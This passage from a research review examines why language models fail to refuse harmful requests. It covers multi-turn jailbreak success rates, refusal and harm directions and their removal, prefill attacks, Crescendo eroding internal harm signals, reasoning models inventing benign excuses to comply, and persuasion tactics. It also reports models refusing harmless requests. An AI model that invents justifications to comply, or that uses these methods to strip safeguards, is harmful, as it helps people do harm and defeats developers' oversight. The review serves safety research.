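Multi-turn attacks may owe much of their success to repeated attempts, since a ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances to get a harmful reply instead of one. If so, an attacker who sent ten separate prompts would do about as well, and the gradual build-up would matter less than it appears to.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and to safeguards that erode as the conversation goes on. But five independent attempts at 35% each would succeed about 88% of the time, so the comparison is no evidence that the conversation helped beyond allowing more attempts. The calculation doesn't rule out such an effect, because some requests are harder than others and real attempts therefore aren't independent.

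Zhang and colleagues examined the matter more carefully. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 requests from HarmBench, first with the generous budgets that the attacks' inventors had used, up to 50 messages to the target. They then capped every attack at ten messages, with no fresh starts and at most three retries per turn. They also looked at what happened when three different judges all had to agree that an attack had succeeded. These are the results for GPT-5:

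| Attack | Full budget | Limited budget | Limited budget, all three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming depended heavily on repeated attempts. ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points across the four target models when its budget shrank. Foot-in-the-Door instead lost most of its successes under stricter judging. Crescendo's success rate hardly changed with the budget on any target. It initially looked like the weakest attack on GPT-5, but under equal conditions it ranked second there and first on the other three targets.

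So the sceptics are largely right about some published attacks. Zhang and colleagues found further support for their view by comparing an attack that prepares a different plan for each run with one that repeats a single approach and relies on random variation in the wording. After enough runs, the two did about equally well, so repeated attempts may explain much of what looks like clever strategy.

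Crescendo is harder to explain this way, because raising its limit from ten messages to fifty barely helped. Zhang and colleagues also found that how an attack composes its messages affected success more than how it retried or revised them. The two strongest attacks both write each message in response to the target's last reply, and Crescendo did much worse when the researchers gave it message-writing methods from other attacks. In Hagendorff and colleagues' second control, an attacker with the same number of turns mostly failed, which also suggests that extra turns alone are not enough.

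*MultiBreak* (2026) compared attacks using one attempt per request. For the same harmful aims, prepared multi-turn conversations succeeded more often than single prompts that an attack model had generated. Using one attempt removes the advantage of repeated runs, but the comparison may still favour the multi-turn conversations. The researchers grouped these by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which suggests that they chose conversations already known to work.

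In the most recent study, *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested how much of a successful conversation the attack needed. They removed the attacker's earliest messages, sent the rest to the target in a new conversation, and let it write fresh replies. They looked for the smallest number of final messages that would get the attack as far as before. If the whole attack had *j* messages and the last *H* were enough, *H*/*j* is the fraction of the attacker's messages that was still needed.

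Attacks of three to five turns needed, on average, about 0.5 to 0.6 of their messages to succeed. In a larger set of 111 successful five-turn attacks, the average was 0.51, or between two and three messages. More than half of the two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. These figures may be slightly low, because the target's replies vary by chance and each shorter version gave the attack another opportunity to succeed.

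This result partly supports both views. Much of the conversation is unnecessary once the attack is complete, which fits the view that the earlier turns were failed attempts or exploration. But the average five-turn attack still needed more than one message. Wei, Lee and Erichson also point out that the attacker may have needed the discarded messages to work out what to ask later. An attacker can learn from a refusal even if keeping it in the history doesn't make the target more likely to comply.

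They also gave failed attacks five more turns. When X-Teaming continued with its whole history, its success rate rose from 13.8% to 22% on GPT-5.6 Luna and from 46.5% to 54.7% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. More attempts evidently still help against current models. However, in every pairing of attack and target, continuing with only part of the history worked better than continuing with all of it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a long conversation steadily weakens a model's resistance. Some of the history seems to hinder the attack, perhaps because it includes refusals and abandoned approaches.

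A cleaner test would give the same attacker an equal number of messages in a single conversation and in separate ones, let it learn from the replies in both cases, and use the same judge. Zhang and colleagues come close, but they tested only multi-turn attacks. On the present evidence, repeated attempts explain a large part of the highest published success rates, while Crescendo and the attacks that still need several messages suggest that the conversation has its own effect.

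The two explanations call for different safeguards. If attackers succeed mainly by trying again, a developer can do a lot by limiting retries and watching for accounts that collect refusals. If the conversation history itself makes the model comply, the developer needs a safeguard that assesses the whole conversation. Neither approach would do much about a task split among several companies' models, because each developer may see only one harmless request.

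## Separate signals for harm and for refusal inside a model

When a model answers a harmful request, the reply alone doesn't show whether the model failed to register the harm or registered it and answered anyway. Schoene and Canca, for example, could only guess why the chatbots in their tests dropped their refusals. The distinction matters because the two failures need different fixes. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, a model that registers harm but doesn't act on it needs a better link between registering harm and refusing, while a model that doesn't register the harm needs more or better safety data.

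To find out whether a model has separate signals for harm and refusal, researchers study open models. The developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model and record its internal calculations while it reads a request.

### Hidden states and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, and it typically contains about four thousand numbers in a model with 7 billion weights. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the hidden states near the end of the input can reflect the whole request.

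A list of numbers can also serve as the coordinates of a point, in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful requests tend to land in one region of that space and harmless ones in another, the arrow from the middle of the harmless region to the middle of the harmful one is a direction along which they differ. To find it, researchers choose a layer and a token position and record the hidden state *z* there for *m* harmful requests *a*₁ … *a*ₘ and *n* harmless requests *b*₁ … *b*ₙ. They average each group and subtract:

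*v* = (1/*m*) Σ *z*(*a*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ *z*(*b*ⱼ)

The result, *v*, is the direction. Measuring how far a new request lies along it is a simple kind of probe. In steering, researchers add the direction to the hidden states while the model runs, or remove it, and see how the reply changes. Steering tests whether the direction affects a behaviour, whereas measurement can only show that the two are correlated.

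### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Chat applications wrap each message in markers that show where the message ends and the model's reply should begin. The researchers compared hidden states at the markers that follow the message, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. From the candidate directions across all layers and markers, they kept the one that best switched refusal off and on without changing much else.

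The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the direction from the hidden states, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers instead. When they added it on 100 harmless requests, refusals rose. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly affected most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but scores on a test of truthfulness consistently fell. The researchers estimated that permanently removing it from a model with 70 billion weights would cost less than $5 in computing. Refusal training therefore gives little protection once a developer has published a model's weights.

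However, the title's "single direction" oversimplifies slightly. The edited Llama 2 70B produced harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt, but only 4.4% with it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The directions for these kinds differed, but steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much.

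Arditi and colleagues also didn't know what their direction represented. They had computed it from harmful requests, which the models nearly always refused, and harmless ones, which the models nearly always answered. They acknowledged that it might represent "harm" or "danger" and that the name "refusal direction" only described its effect.

### A toy example with two coordinates

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for harm and one for refusal, and the model refused whenever the refusal number was above 0.5. Here are four invented requests:

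| Request | Harm | Refusal | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.9 | 0.8 | Refuses |
| Harmful, in an unusual wording | 0.9 | 0.2 | Registers the harm and answers |
| Harmless, with an alarming word in it | 0.1 | 0.9 | Refuses needlessly |
| Ordinary and harmless | 0.1 | 0.1 | Answers |

A researcher who compares only the plainly harmful request with the ordinary one gets the direction (0.9, 0.8) − (0.1, 0.1) = (0.8, 0.7), which mixes harm and refusal almost equally. To score a request along this direction, the researcher multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The unusually worded harmful request scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, and the harmless request with the alarming word scores 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.71. The scores are close even though the model answers the harmful request and refuses the harmless one.

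A direction computed from clear-cut cases therefore can't show whether harm and refusal are separate signals. Researchers need the mismatched requests in the middle of the table to test that.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, steered a small model along its refusal direction while it wrote its replies to 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The model failed to refuse 74% of the time when steered hardest away from refusal, 48% with no steering, and 21% when steered hardest towards it. The rate fell at every step in between, so the signal seems to make refusal more or less likely rather than switch it on at a fixed point.

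### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just before the reply

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the mismatched requests. The study used three open models: Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3 Instruct 8B from Meta, and Qwen2 Instruct 7B from Alibaba.

The researchers examined the hidden states at two tokens: the last token of the user's request and the last of the closing markers that follow it, just before the reply begins. Both can carry information about the whole request. When the researchers left out the closing markers, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2. This suggested that the models form much of their refusal while processing the markers, and that the end of the request might hold something else, such as a signal of harm.

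To test this, the researchers took harmful requests that a model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. They averaged the hidden states of each group, at each position and layer, to get two centres, *R* for the refused harmful requests and *A* for the answered harmless ones. They then scored the hidden state *z* of any other request by comparing it with both:

score = cos(*z*, *R*) − cos(*z*, *A*)

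Here cos stands for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A request with a similarity of 0.8 to *R* and 0.5 to *A* has a score of 0.3, which is positive and so places it in the cluster of refused harmful requests. A negative score would place it in the cluster of answered harmless ones.

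Zhao and colleagues then scored the harmful requests that the model had answered and the harmless ones that it had refused. Llama 3, for example, refused a question about how to "strangle" options, a finance term. The harmful requests that the model answered should get positive scores at a position that reflects harm and negative scores at one that reflects refusal.

At the last token of the request, requests clustered by whether they were harmful. In all three models, harmful requests that the model had answered were on average closer to the refused harmful requests than to the answered harmless ones, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. Just before the reply, requests clustered instead by whether the model had refused them, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but the last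 token of the request was the only one where both answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests clustered by harm in all three models.

They call this score, averaged over the layers, the model's "belief" about harm, though it is only a difference between two similarities. Many, but not all, of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered had positive harm scores. On requests that the model handled correctly, the harm and refusal scores tended to rise and fall together.

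The comparison between positions isn't perfectly matched either. The paper's appendix indicates that the researchers chose the answered harmful requests separately for each position, partly because such requests were easier to find without the closing markers. Differences between the requests may therefore explain some of the reversal.

### The reply-inversion test

The clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues used steering. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction from refused and answered requests just before the reply. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles.

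Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%, while in the other two models the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect. A model may have refused because it now registered the request as harmful, or simply because the steering made it more likely to decline.

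The researchers distinguished between these explanations using a task for which the two predict opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm signal should produce "Certainly", while a stronger refusal signal should produce "No", since that is also a typical way to decline.

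Qwen2 behaved as predicted. It normally replied "No" to the question about a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. Results were similar with other phrasings of the question and with Llama 3. The researchers had to adapt the question to each model because these small models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question.

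The strongest evidence in the paper is that the harmfulness direction made the model say "Certainly", which a general push towards refusal can't explain. The evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm is weaker, because the researchers didn't apply the two directions to the same tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to the whole input, including the closing markers. Adding it at those markers may push the model towards "No" whatever it has registered about harm, which could hide a change in its judgement.

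Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test with mixed results. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B. It also flipped 23% from Llama 3.1 8B at first, but none in a stricter repeat that matched the size of the push and included random directions for comparison. Any large enough push can disturb a model's answers, so the first Llama result isn't reliable evidence of a causal effect.

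Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction depends on the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions had an average similarity of 0.89. They then subtracted different harmfulness directions from hate, harassment and violence requests and measured how often the model switched to "No". It switched for 100% of the requests with either the category's own direction or the one for adult content, but for only 32% with the one for political campaigning and 52% with a direction averaged over all categories. A single "harmfulness direction" is therefore a simplification, and a probe built from a few kinds of harm may miss others.

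In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models then answered new harmful requests too, but their harm scores, measured at the end of the request, hardly changed. This is one reason the researchers proposed using the harm signal as a filter, called Latent Guard.

### What a probe can and can't show

A probe may detect something other than what the researcher intended. If every request about endings had a question mark in the bookshop's test set and no other request did, a probe for spoilers could succeed by detecting question marks.

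Chang and colleagues found a similar problem. They gave the same safety training to small models from 75 separate pretraining runs and, following Zhao and colleagues, computed a harm direction at the last token of the request. This direction mostly reflected how a request ended. In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the last token explained 97% to 99% of the variation along the direction, and 84% of the harmful requests ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Some signal remained after the researchers corrected for this, but they decided they couldn't use the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

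The same problem could affect the clusters Zhao and colleagues found, because they too drew harmful and harmless requests largely from different datasets, which may differ in style as well as in harm. Differences in style explain the reply-inversion test less convincingly, because a signal for a missing full stop shouldn't produce a reply that the request could cause harm.

Even a probe that does detect harm can't show that the signal affects whether the model refuses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* withdrew its claim about internal signals, mainly because only correlations supported its probe, whereas Arditi and colleagues had chosen their refusal direction by testing its effects.

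Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what refusal depends on in OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, using 42 pairs of similarly worded requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal state from one request in each pair to the other, then measured how much of the full effect on refusal and on moral judgement this reproduced. As the copied part covered more of the model's moral content, the share reproduced rose from 5% to 66% for moral judgement but levelled off at about a quarter for refusal, near the 33% that came from the harm direction alone.

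Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow harm signal and little on the model's other representations of right and wrong. However, the sample was small, and the uncertainty range for the overall gap between judgement and refusal included zero. Llama 3.1 8B had a different result, 85% for refusal and 79% for judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on broad moral content. The basis for refusal may vary considerably between models, so a finding about one model is weak evidence about another.

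### Larger models and closed ones

Zhao and colleagues present their paper as an existence proof. They accept that the harm and refusal signals could be intertwined in places, and that larger models might work differently.

Later work partly supports both cautions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B overlap most around layer 12 and separate in later layers, so whether the signals look separate depends on the layer measured. They found the same structure in five families of open models and extended their analysis to versions of Llama and Qwen with 70 and 72 billion weights. This work was the basis for a defence that trains a model to link the two signals. In OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a similarity of only 0.16 between the harm and refusal signals. *The Geometry of Harmfulness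 in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that the signals are also partially distinct in attacks spread over several turns, where harm is easier to read than refusal.

Size alone therefore seems unlikely to remove the separation between the harm and refusal signals, at least up to about 70 billion weights. But none of these studies covers a leading closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or the current Claude models, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. Anthropic's use of a probe to screen traffic suggests that signs of danger can be read inside its models, but not that they are separate from refusal. Closed models have also had newer safety training, which could link the two signals more closely.

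Outside researchers can't resolve this for a closed model by using a direction found in an open one. Chang and colleagues compared models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds, and found that their refusal directions had an average similarity of about zero. Models from the same pretraining run, whose safety training differed only in the order of the examples, had an average similarity of 0.95. Internal coordinates apparently differ from one pretraining run to another, so the developers of closed models would have to repeat these experiments or give outside researchers the access to do it.

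## Why a model that recognises harm may still answer

A model that answers a harmful request may have recognised the harm, missed it, or recognised it at first but not later. Researchers have found evidence of all three, in different models and under different attacks. They also measure recognition differently, so two studies can reach different conclusions about whether a model recognised harm even when the models behaved alike.

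### What counts as recognising harm

Suppose the bookshop's assistant has revealed the ending of a detective novel, and the shop wants to know whether the assistant recognised that the customer was asking for a spoiler. The shop could get different answers from probing the assistant's internal states, asking it whether the request was for a spoiler, reading the reasoning it wrote before answering, and checking whether it refuses such requests.

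A probe comes closest to showing what the model registered while it processed the request, but it may work only on requests like those in its training examples. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on ordinary instructions and on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. The probe scored AdvBench requests at 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but harmful requests from another set averaged only 0.49. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the probe caught more harmful requests but also flagged 64% of harmless questions that sounded alarming, up from 12%. A low score may therefore mean only that the request was worded differently from the training examples.

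Asking a model whether a request is harmful shows whether it can classify the request correctly, but the question itself brings up the subject of harm. The model may not have made that classification while answering the request, just as a proofreader reading for pleasure can miss misspellings they would catch at work.

If a model writes in its reasoning that a request is illegal and then answers it, that is good evidence that it recognised the request as illegal. If it doesn't write this, that is much weaker evidence that it failed to recognise it, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

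Refusal is the weakest evidence of the four, because a model can evidently refuse without registering much harm. Kwon found that a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, refused 59% of the harmless questions that sounded alarming, although the probe gave them a low average score of 0.225. It refused only 8% of ordinary instructions, but the two groups came from different datasets, so the alarming words may not account for the whole difference.

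Researchers also have to decide what the model should recognise. It might recognise that a topic is dangerous without recognising that the user means to do harm, or that its answer would help them do it. A toxicologist and a poisoner may ask about the same substances, so a model that recognises the topic still has to make most of the judgement about the request.

### Understanding and refusal side by side

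Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured understanding and refusal separately. They used 2,902 harmful requests to test assistants of the kind found in smart glasses, which receive video from the wearer's viewpoint together with a spoken request. They recorded whether each model refused, and also asked it what the user wanted to do, whether this could cause harm, and if so to whom and how.

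A judge model compared the answers with reference answers. It counted a request as understood if the tested model had identified the action and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. The researchers chose that threshold because its results best matched human reviewers' judgements on 225 replies.

Crossing the two measurements gives four outcomes, which Han and colleagues named. These are the shares of requests for the nine models they tested in this way:

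| Model | Understood and refused ("ideal guard") | Understood but answered ("alignment gap") | Refused without understanding ("reflexive refusal") | Neither understood nor refused ("comprehension gap") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 17.7% | 15.6% | 36.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 43.9% |
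| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 13.9% | 33.0% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 7.2% | 24.0% | 6.2% | 62.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 7.1% | 12.8% | 26.7% | 53.4% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

The nine models together refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the rest. They were about twice as likely to refuse a request they understood, but they still answered half of those requests. Meta's Muse Spark raises the average, and the other eight models refused only about 40% of the requests they understood. Baichuan-Omni refused at almost the same rate whether it understood the request (36%) or not (33%).

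Most of the unsafe answers from the seven open models went to requests that they hadn't recognised as harmful. For Gemini and Muse Spark, about 62% of the unsafe answers came after the model had recognised the harm. As models get better at recognising harm, a larger share of their remaining failures may involve harm that they recognised, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Most models did worst when the wearer was at risk. Gemini understood 84.4% of requests that would harm someone visible in the video, but only 46.8% of those that would harm the wearer. The models most often judged the requests about the wearer entirely harmless. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat such risks as a personal choice.

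These were plain requests with no jailbreak, so the table can't show how often each outcome occurs under attack. The standard for understanding was also demanding. VITA-1.5 identified the requested action in only a third of cases, so many of its failures probably came more from misunderstanding the request than from misjudging harm. Because the researchers asked about harm separately, a model they counted as understanding a request may not have recognised the harm when it answered.

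### When the reply has already gone wrong

The clearest evidence of a model registering harm and answering anyway comes from attacks that act on the start of its reply and leave the user's request unchanged. In July 2026, Kwon studied one such attack on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. It cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 98% to 24%, while a probe of the model's internal states separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 1.00.

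AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a score ranks two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(*s*(harmful) > *s*(harmless))

AUC is the share of pairs of one harmful and one harmless request in which the harmful request scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and an AUC of 1.00 means that every harmful request scored above every harmless one. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a probe can rank one set of requests perfectly and still give misleading scores on another, as Kwon's probe did.

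The experiment can't show whether the attack left the model's recognition of harm intact. The probe reads the last token of the request, and the attack affects only what comes after that token, so the reading must be identical with and without the attack. Kwon acknowledges this.

Under attack, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered harmful requests even though their harm readings were strong. These requests had an average probe score of 0.975, compared with 0.966 when the model refused them without the attack and 0.055 for harmless requests. Weak recognition therefore can't explain the answers. Kwon also tried a milder version of the attack, under which the model refused 41 of 70 requests. The harm score modestly predicted which ones it refused, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer. The harm signal seems to make refusal more likely, but the full attack overrides it.

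To find where refusal fails, Kwon added the harm direction back into the hidden states during the reply. Adding it throughout the opening stretch, which included 18 generated tokens, brought refusals back to 41%. Adding it only in the first half of that stretch gave 42%, while adding it only in the second half gave 6%, even at double strength. The first few words apparently determine whether the model refuses.

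Replacing the model's state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful requests restored refusal every time. But using a state from harmless requests as a control did the same, so the intervention had merely disrupted the answer. In another method, Kwon measured how the model's state during a refusal differed from its state under attack, then added that difference in the early part of the reply. Refusals of new requests rose from about zero to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

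Kwon also tested why the reply continues as it does. Attention lets a token's hidden state draw on earlier tokens. Blocking the early reply's attention to the part the attack had affected raised refusals from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention elsewhere, and the refusal rate was 1%. Kwon repeated both tests on a version of the model without safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25% with the block and stayed at 64% in the control.

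The last comparison matters most because a model without safety training has no refusal mechanism for the attack to suppress. Its reply continued as it had begun, as language models' replies tend to, and the same tendency seems to account for most of the safety-trained model's behaviour. This fits the competing-objectives explanation that researchers proposed in 2023. Safety training did have some effect. When Kwon applied the block, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much probability to refusal words as the model without safety training.

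Kwon, an independent researcher, worked alone and tested models with at most 14 billion weights. The block did not cleanly restore refusals in the safety-trained 7B model, so this part of the account may not hold for larger models. Kwon counted refusals by matching phrases, which can mistake a harmless evasion for compliance, but a closer reading of 48 answers from the smallest model found harmful content in 45. Some models produced a warning that the activity was illegal, followed by an explanation of it. The disclaimers that Hagendorff and colleagues saw in their multi-agent tests could have a similar origin.

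### When recognition itself fades

Crescendo poses a harder problem because its messages contain hardly any harmful text for the model to recognise. In July 2025, researchers at Microsoft, including Crescendo's lead author, examined how such conversations affect the internal states of Llama 3 8B and a version of it with RR (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*). RR, one of the defences that Scale AI's human testers attacked, retrains the model so that its internal states change sharply on harmful content, which disrupts the answer.

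They first trained a probe on the hidden states of replies from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. It classified new tokens from such exchanges with more than 99% accuracy. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and gave the model only the last *k* turns of each, for every *k* from 1 to the whole conversation, keeping the final reply unchanged. Each time they measured the share of tokens in the final reply that the probe classified as harmful.

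That share tended to fall as the researchers included more of the conversation, usually with a sharp drop between one turn and two. It rose significantly when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same harmful content. The reply was identical in every case, so the change came entirely from the preceding text. After a full Crescendo conversation, the models' internal states for the harmful reply were closer to those for harmless text.

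In these conversations, the model seems to detect much less of the harm in what it is writing, or none of it. So not every jailbreak involves a model that recognises a request as harmful and answers anyway. Strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing would do little good if the model detected hardly any harm.

It would also explain why RR works so much better against single prompts. Its developers reported that it cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo, it succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with RR and 64.2% against the original. RR trains a model to disrupt the internal states that single harmful requests produce, and Crescendo apparently produces different ones.

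In a further test, the researchers put the whole history into one user message, and the probe's readings hardly changed. In another, they hid the model's earlier replies, and the harmful share rose in some conversations and barely moved in others. These results suggest that the content of the earlier text matters more than who wrote it, whereas Crescendo's inventors had suggested that models are especially influenced by their own text.

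But the study covered only five conversations on two versions of one small model, which is a narrow basis for a general account. It is also correlational, since nobody changed the harm signal to see whether the model would then refuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may be responding to some other difference between short and long exchanges. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* found that harm remained easier to read than refusal in attacks over several turns, so a probe trained on conversations might detect a signal that this one missed.

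The study by Bullwinkel and colleagues doesn't strictly contradict Kwon's. Kwon's probe read the end of a plainly harmful request, while Bullwinkel and colleagues read the tokens of a reply that followed mild requests. A model could represent harm at the end of the harmful request but not in the reply.

### When the model assumes a harmless purpose

In both of these cases an attacker has altered the input, but *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes reasoning models that answer plainly worded harmful requests after generating arguments for doing so. Developers made these models by further training ordinary safety-trained models on mathematics, science or programming.

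Yong and Bach gave 313 plainly harmful requests to such models, which had 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The reasoning versions gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the original models. In their reasoning, the models often assumed that the user was a security professional or a student, or that the question was hypothetical, although nothing in the request suggested it. The models came up with these reasons themselves, whereas in Schoene and Canca's self-harm tests users had given the chatbots a different reason for asking.

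The evidence that the models recognised harm is fairly strong because it comes from two methods. In more than 85% of the cases in which a model's reasoning justified giving an unsafe answer, the reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

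However, recognition of harm didn't stay constant during the reasoning. Working mainly with s1.1 7B, Yong and Bach found directions in the model's internal states that correspond to perceived harm and compliance. After a sentence that excused the request, perceived harm fell by 2.9 points on their scale and compliance rose by 3.1. When they kept the earlier reasoning but had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer contained an excuse, perceived harm changed by only 0.1 and compliance by −0.2.

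This is a good control, since only the sentence differed, but it doesn't quite prove that the model's judgement of harm had changed. Kwon found that a similar reading taken inside a reply largely reflected the words at that point, and a sentence about a curious student contains less alarming words than one about a crime. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the words fixed. Yong and Bach also used steering to increase perceived harm, which brought refusals back. But Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that such steering may simply make the model more likely to decline.

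The excuses appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, so many of the rest must have another cause. The most likely one is that the extra training made the models more compliant in general. Even before s1.1 began to reason, its internal states at the end of a harmful request pointed strongly towards compliance, while those of the original model pointed away from it.

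A further experiment supports this. When the researchers added as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, so an excuse was evidently not enough to produce an unsafe answer once the model had become less compliant.

The headline rates depend on choices in the test design. Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, which is a low bar for calling an answer unsafe. They also fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, and with a longer limit the models might have switched to refusing, or produced more justifications for complying. They tested only open models, and the fix took little effort, so the results are stronger evidence about developers who skip safety training after reasoning training than about reasoning models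 in general.

### Persuasion and social cues

Persuasion can lead people to agree to requests they know they should refuse, and it can also make models more likely to comply. A group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, which includes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, has run two large experiments on this. They tested the seven principles from Cialdini's book on influence, such as authority, commitment and unity (a sense of shared identity). *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised the model's compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%.

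In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then repeated the experiment more carefully on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the requests concerned regulated drugs or a chemical used to make them. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control that didn't. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

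Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. A judge model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance. Its grades correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73, which is fairly good but leaves room for error in individual cases.

The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it means the 16-point rise applies to borderline requests. Persuasion may have much less effect on requests that models always refuse.

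Compliance also varied widely across the control prompts, which used none of the principles. It ranged from 19% to 57%, so differences in format and setting mattered more than the average effect of persuasion. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. But its prompt, unlike its control, included an earlier exchange in which the model had answered a related question, and the model may have kept answering for that reason. Excluding commitment, the average rise is about 12 points.

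It isn't clear how this relates to recognising harm, because the researchers didn't measure whether the models recognised any. They did find that the models sometimes identified the persuasion in their reasoning, for instance by noting that the user was trying to flatter them. But a model could recognise flattery without recognising that the request was dangerous.

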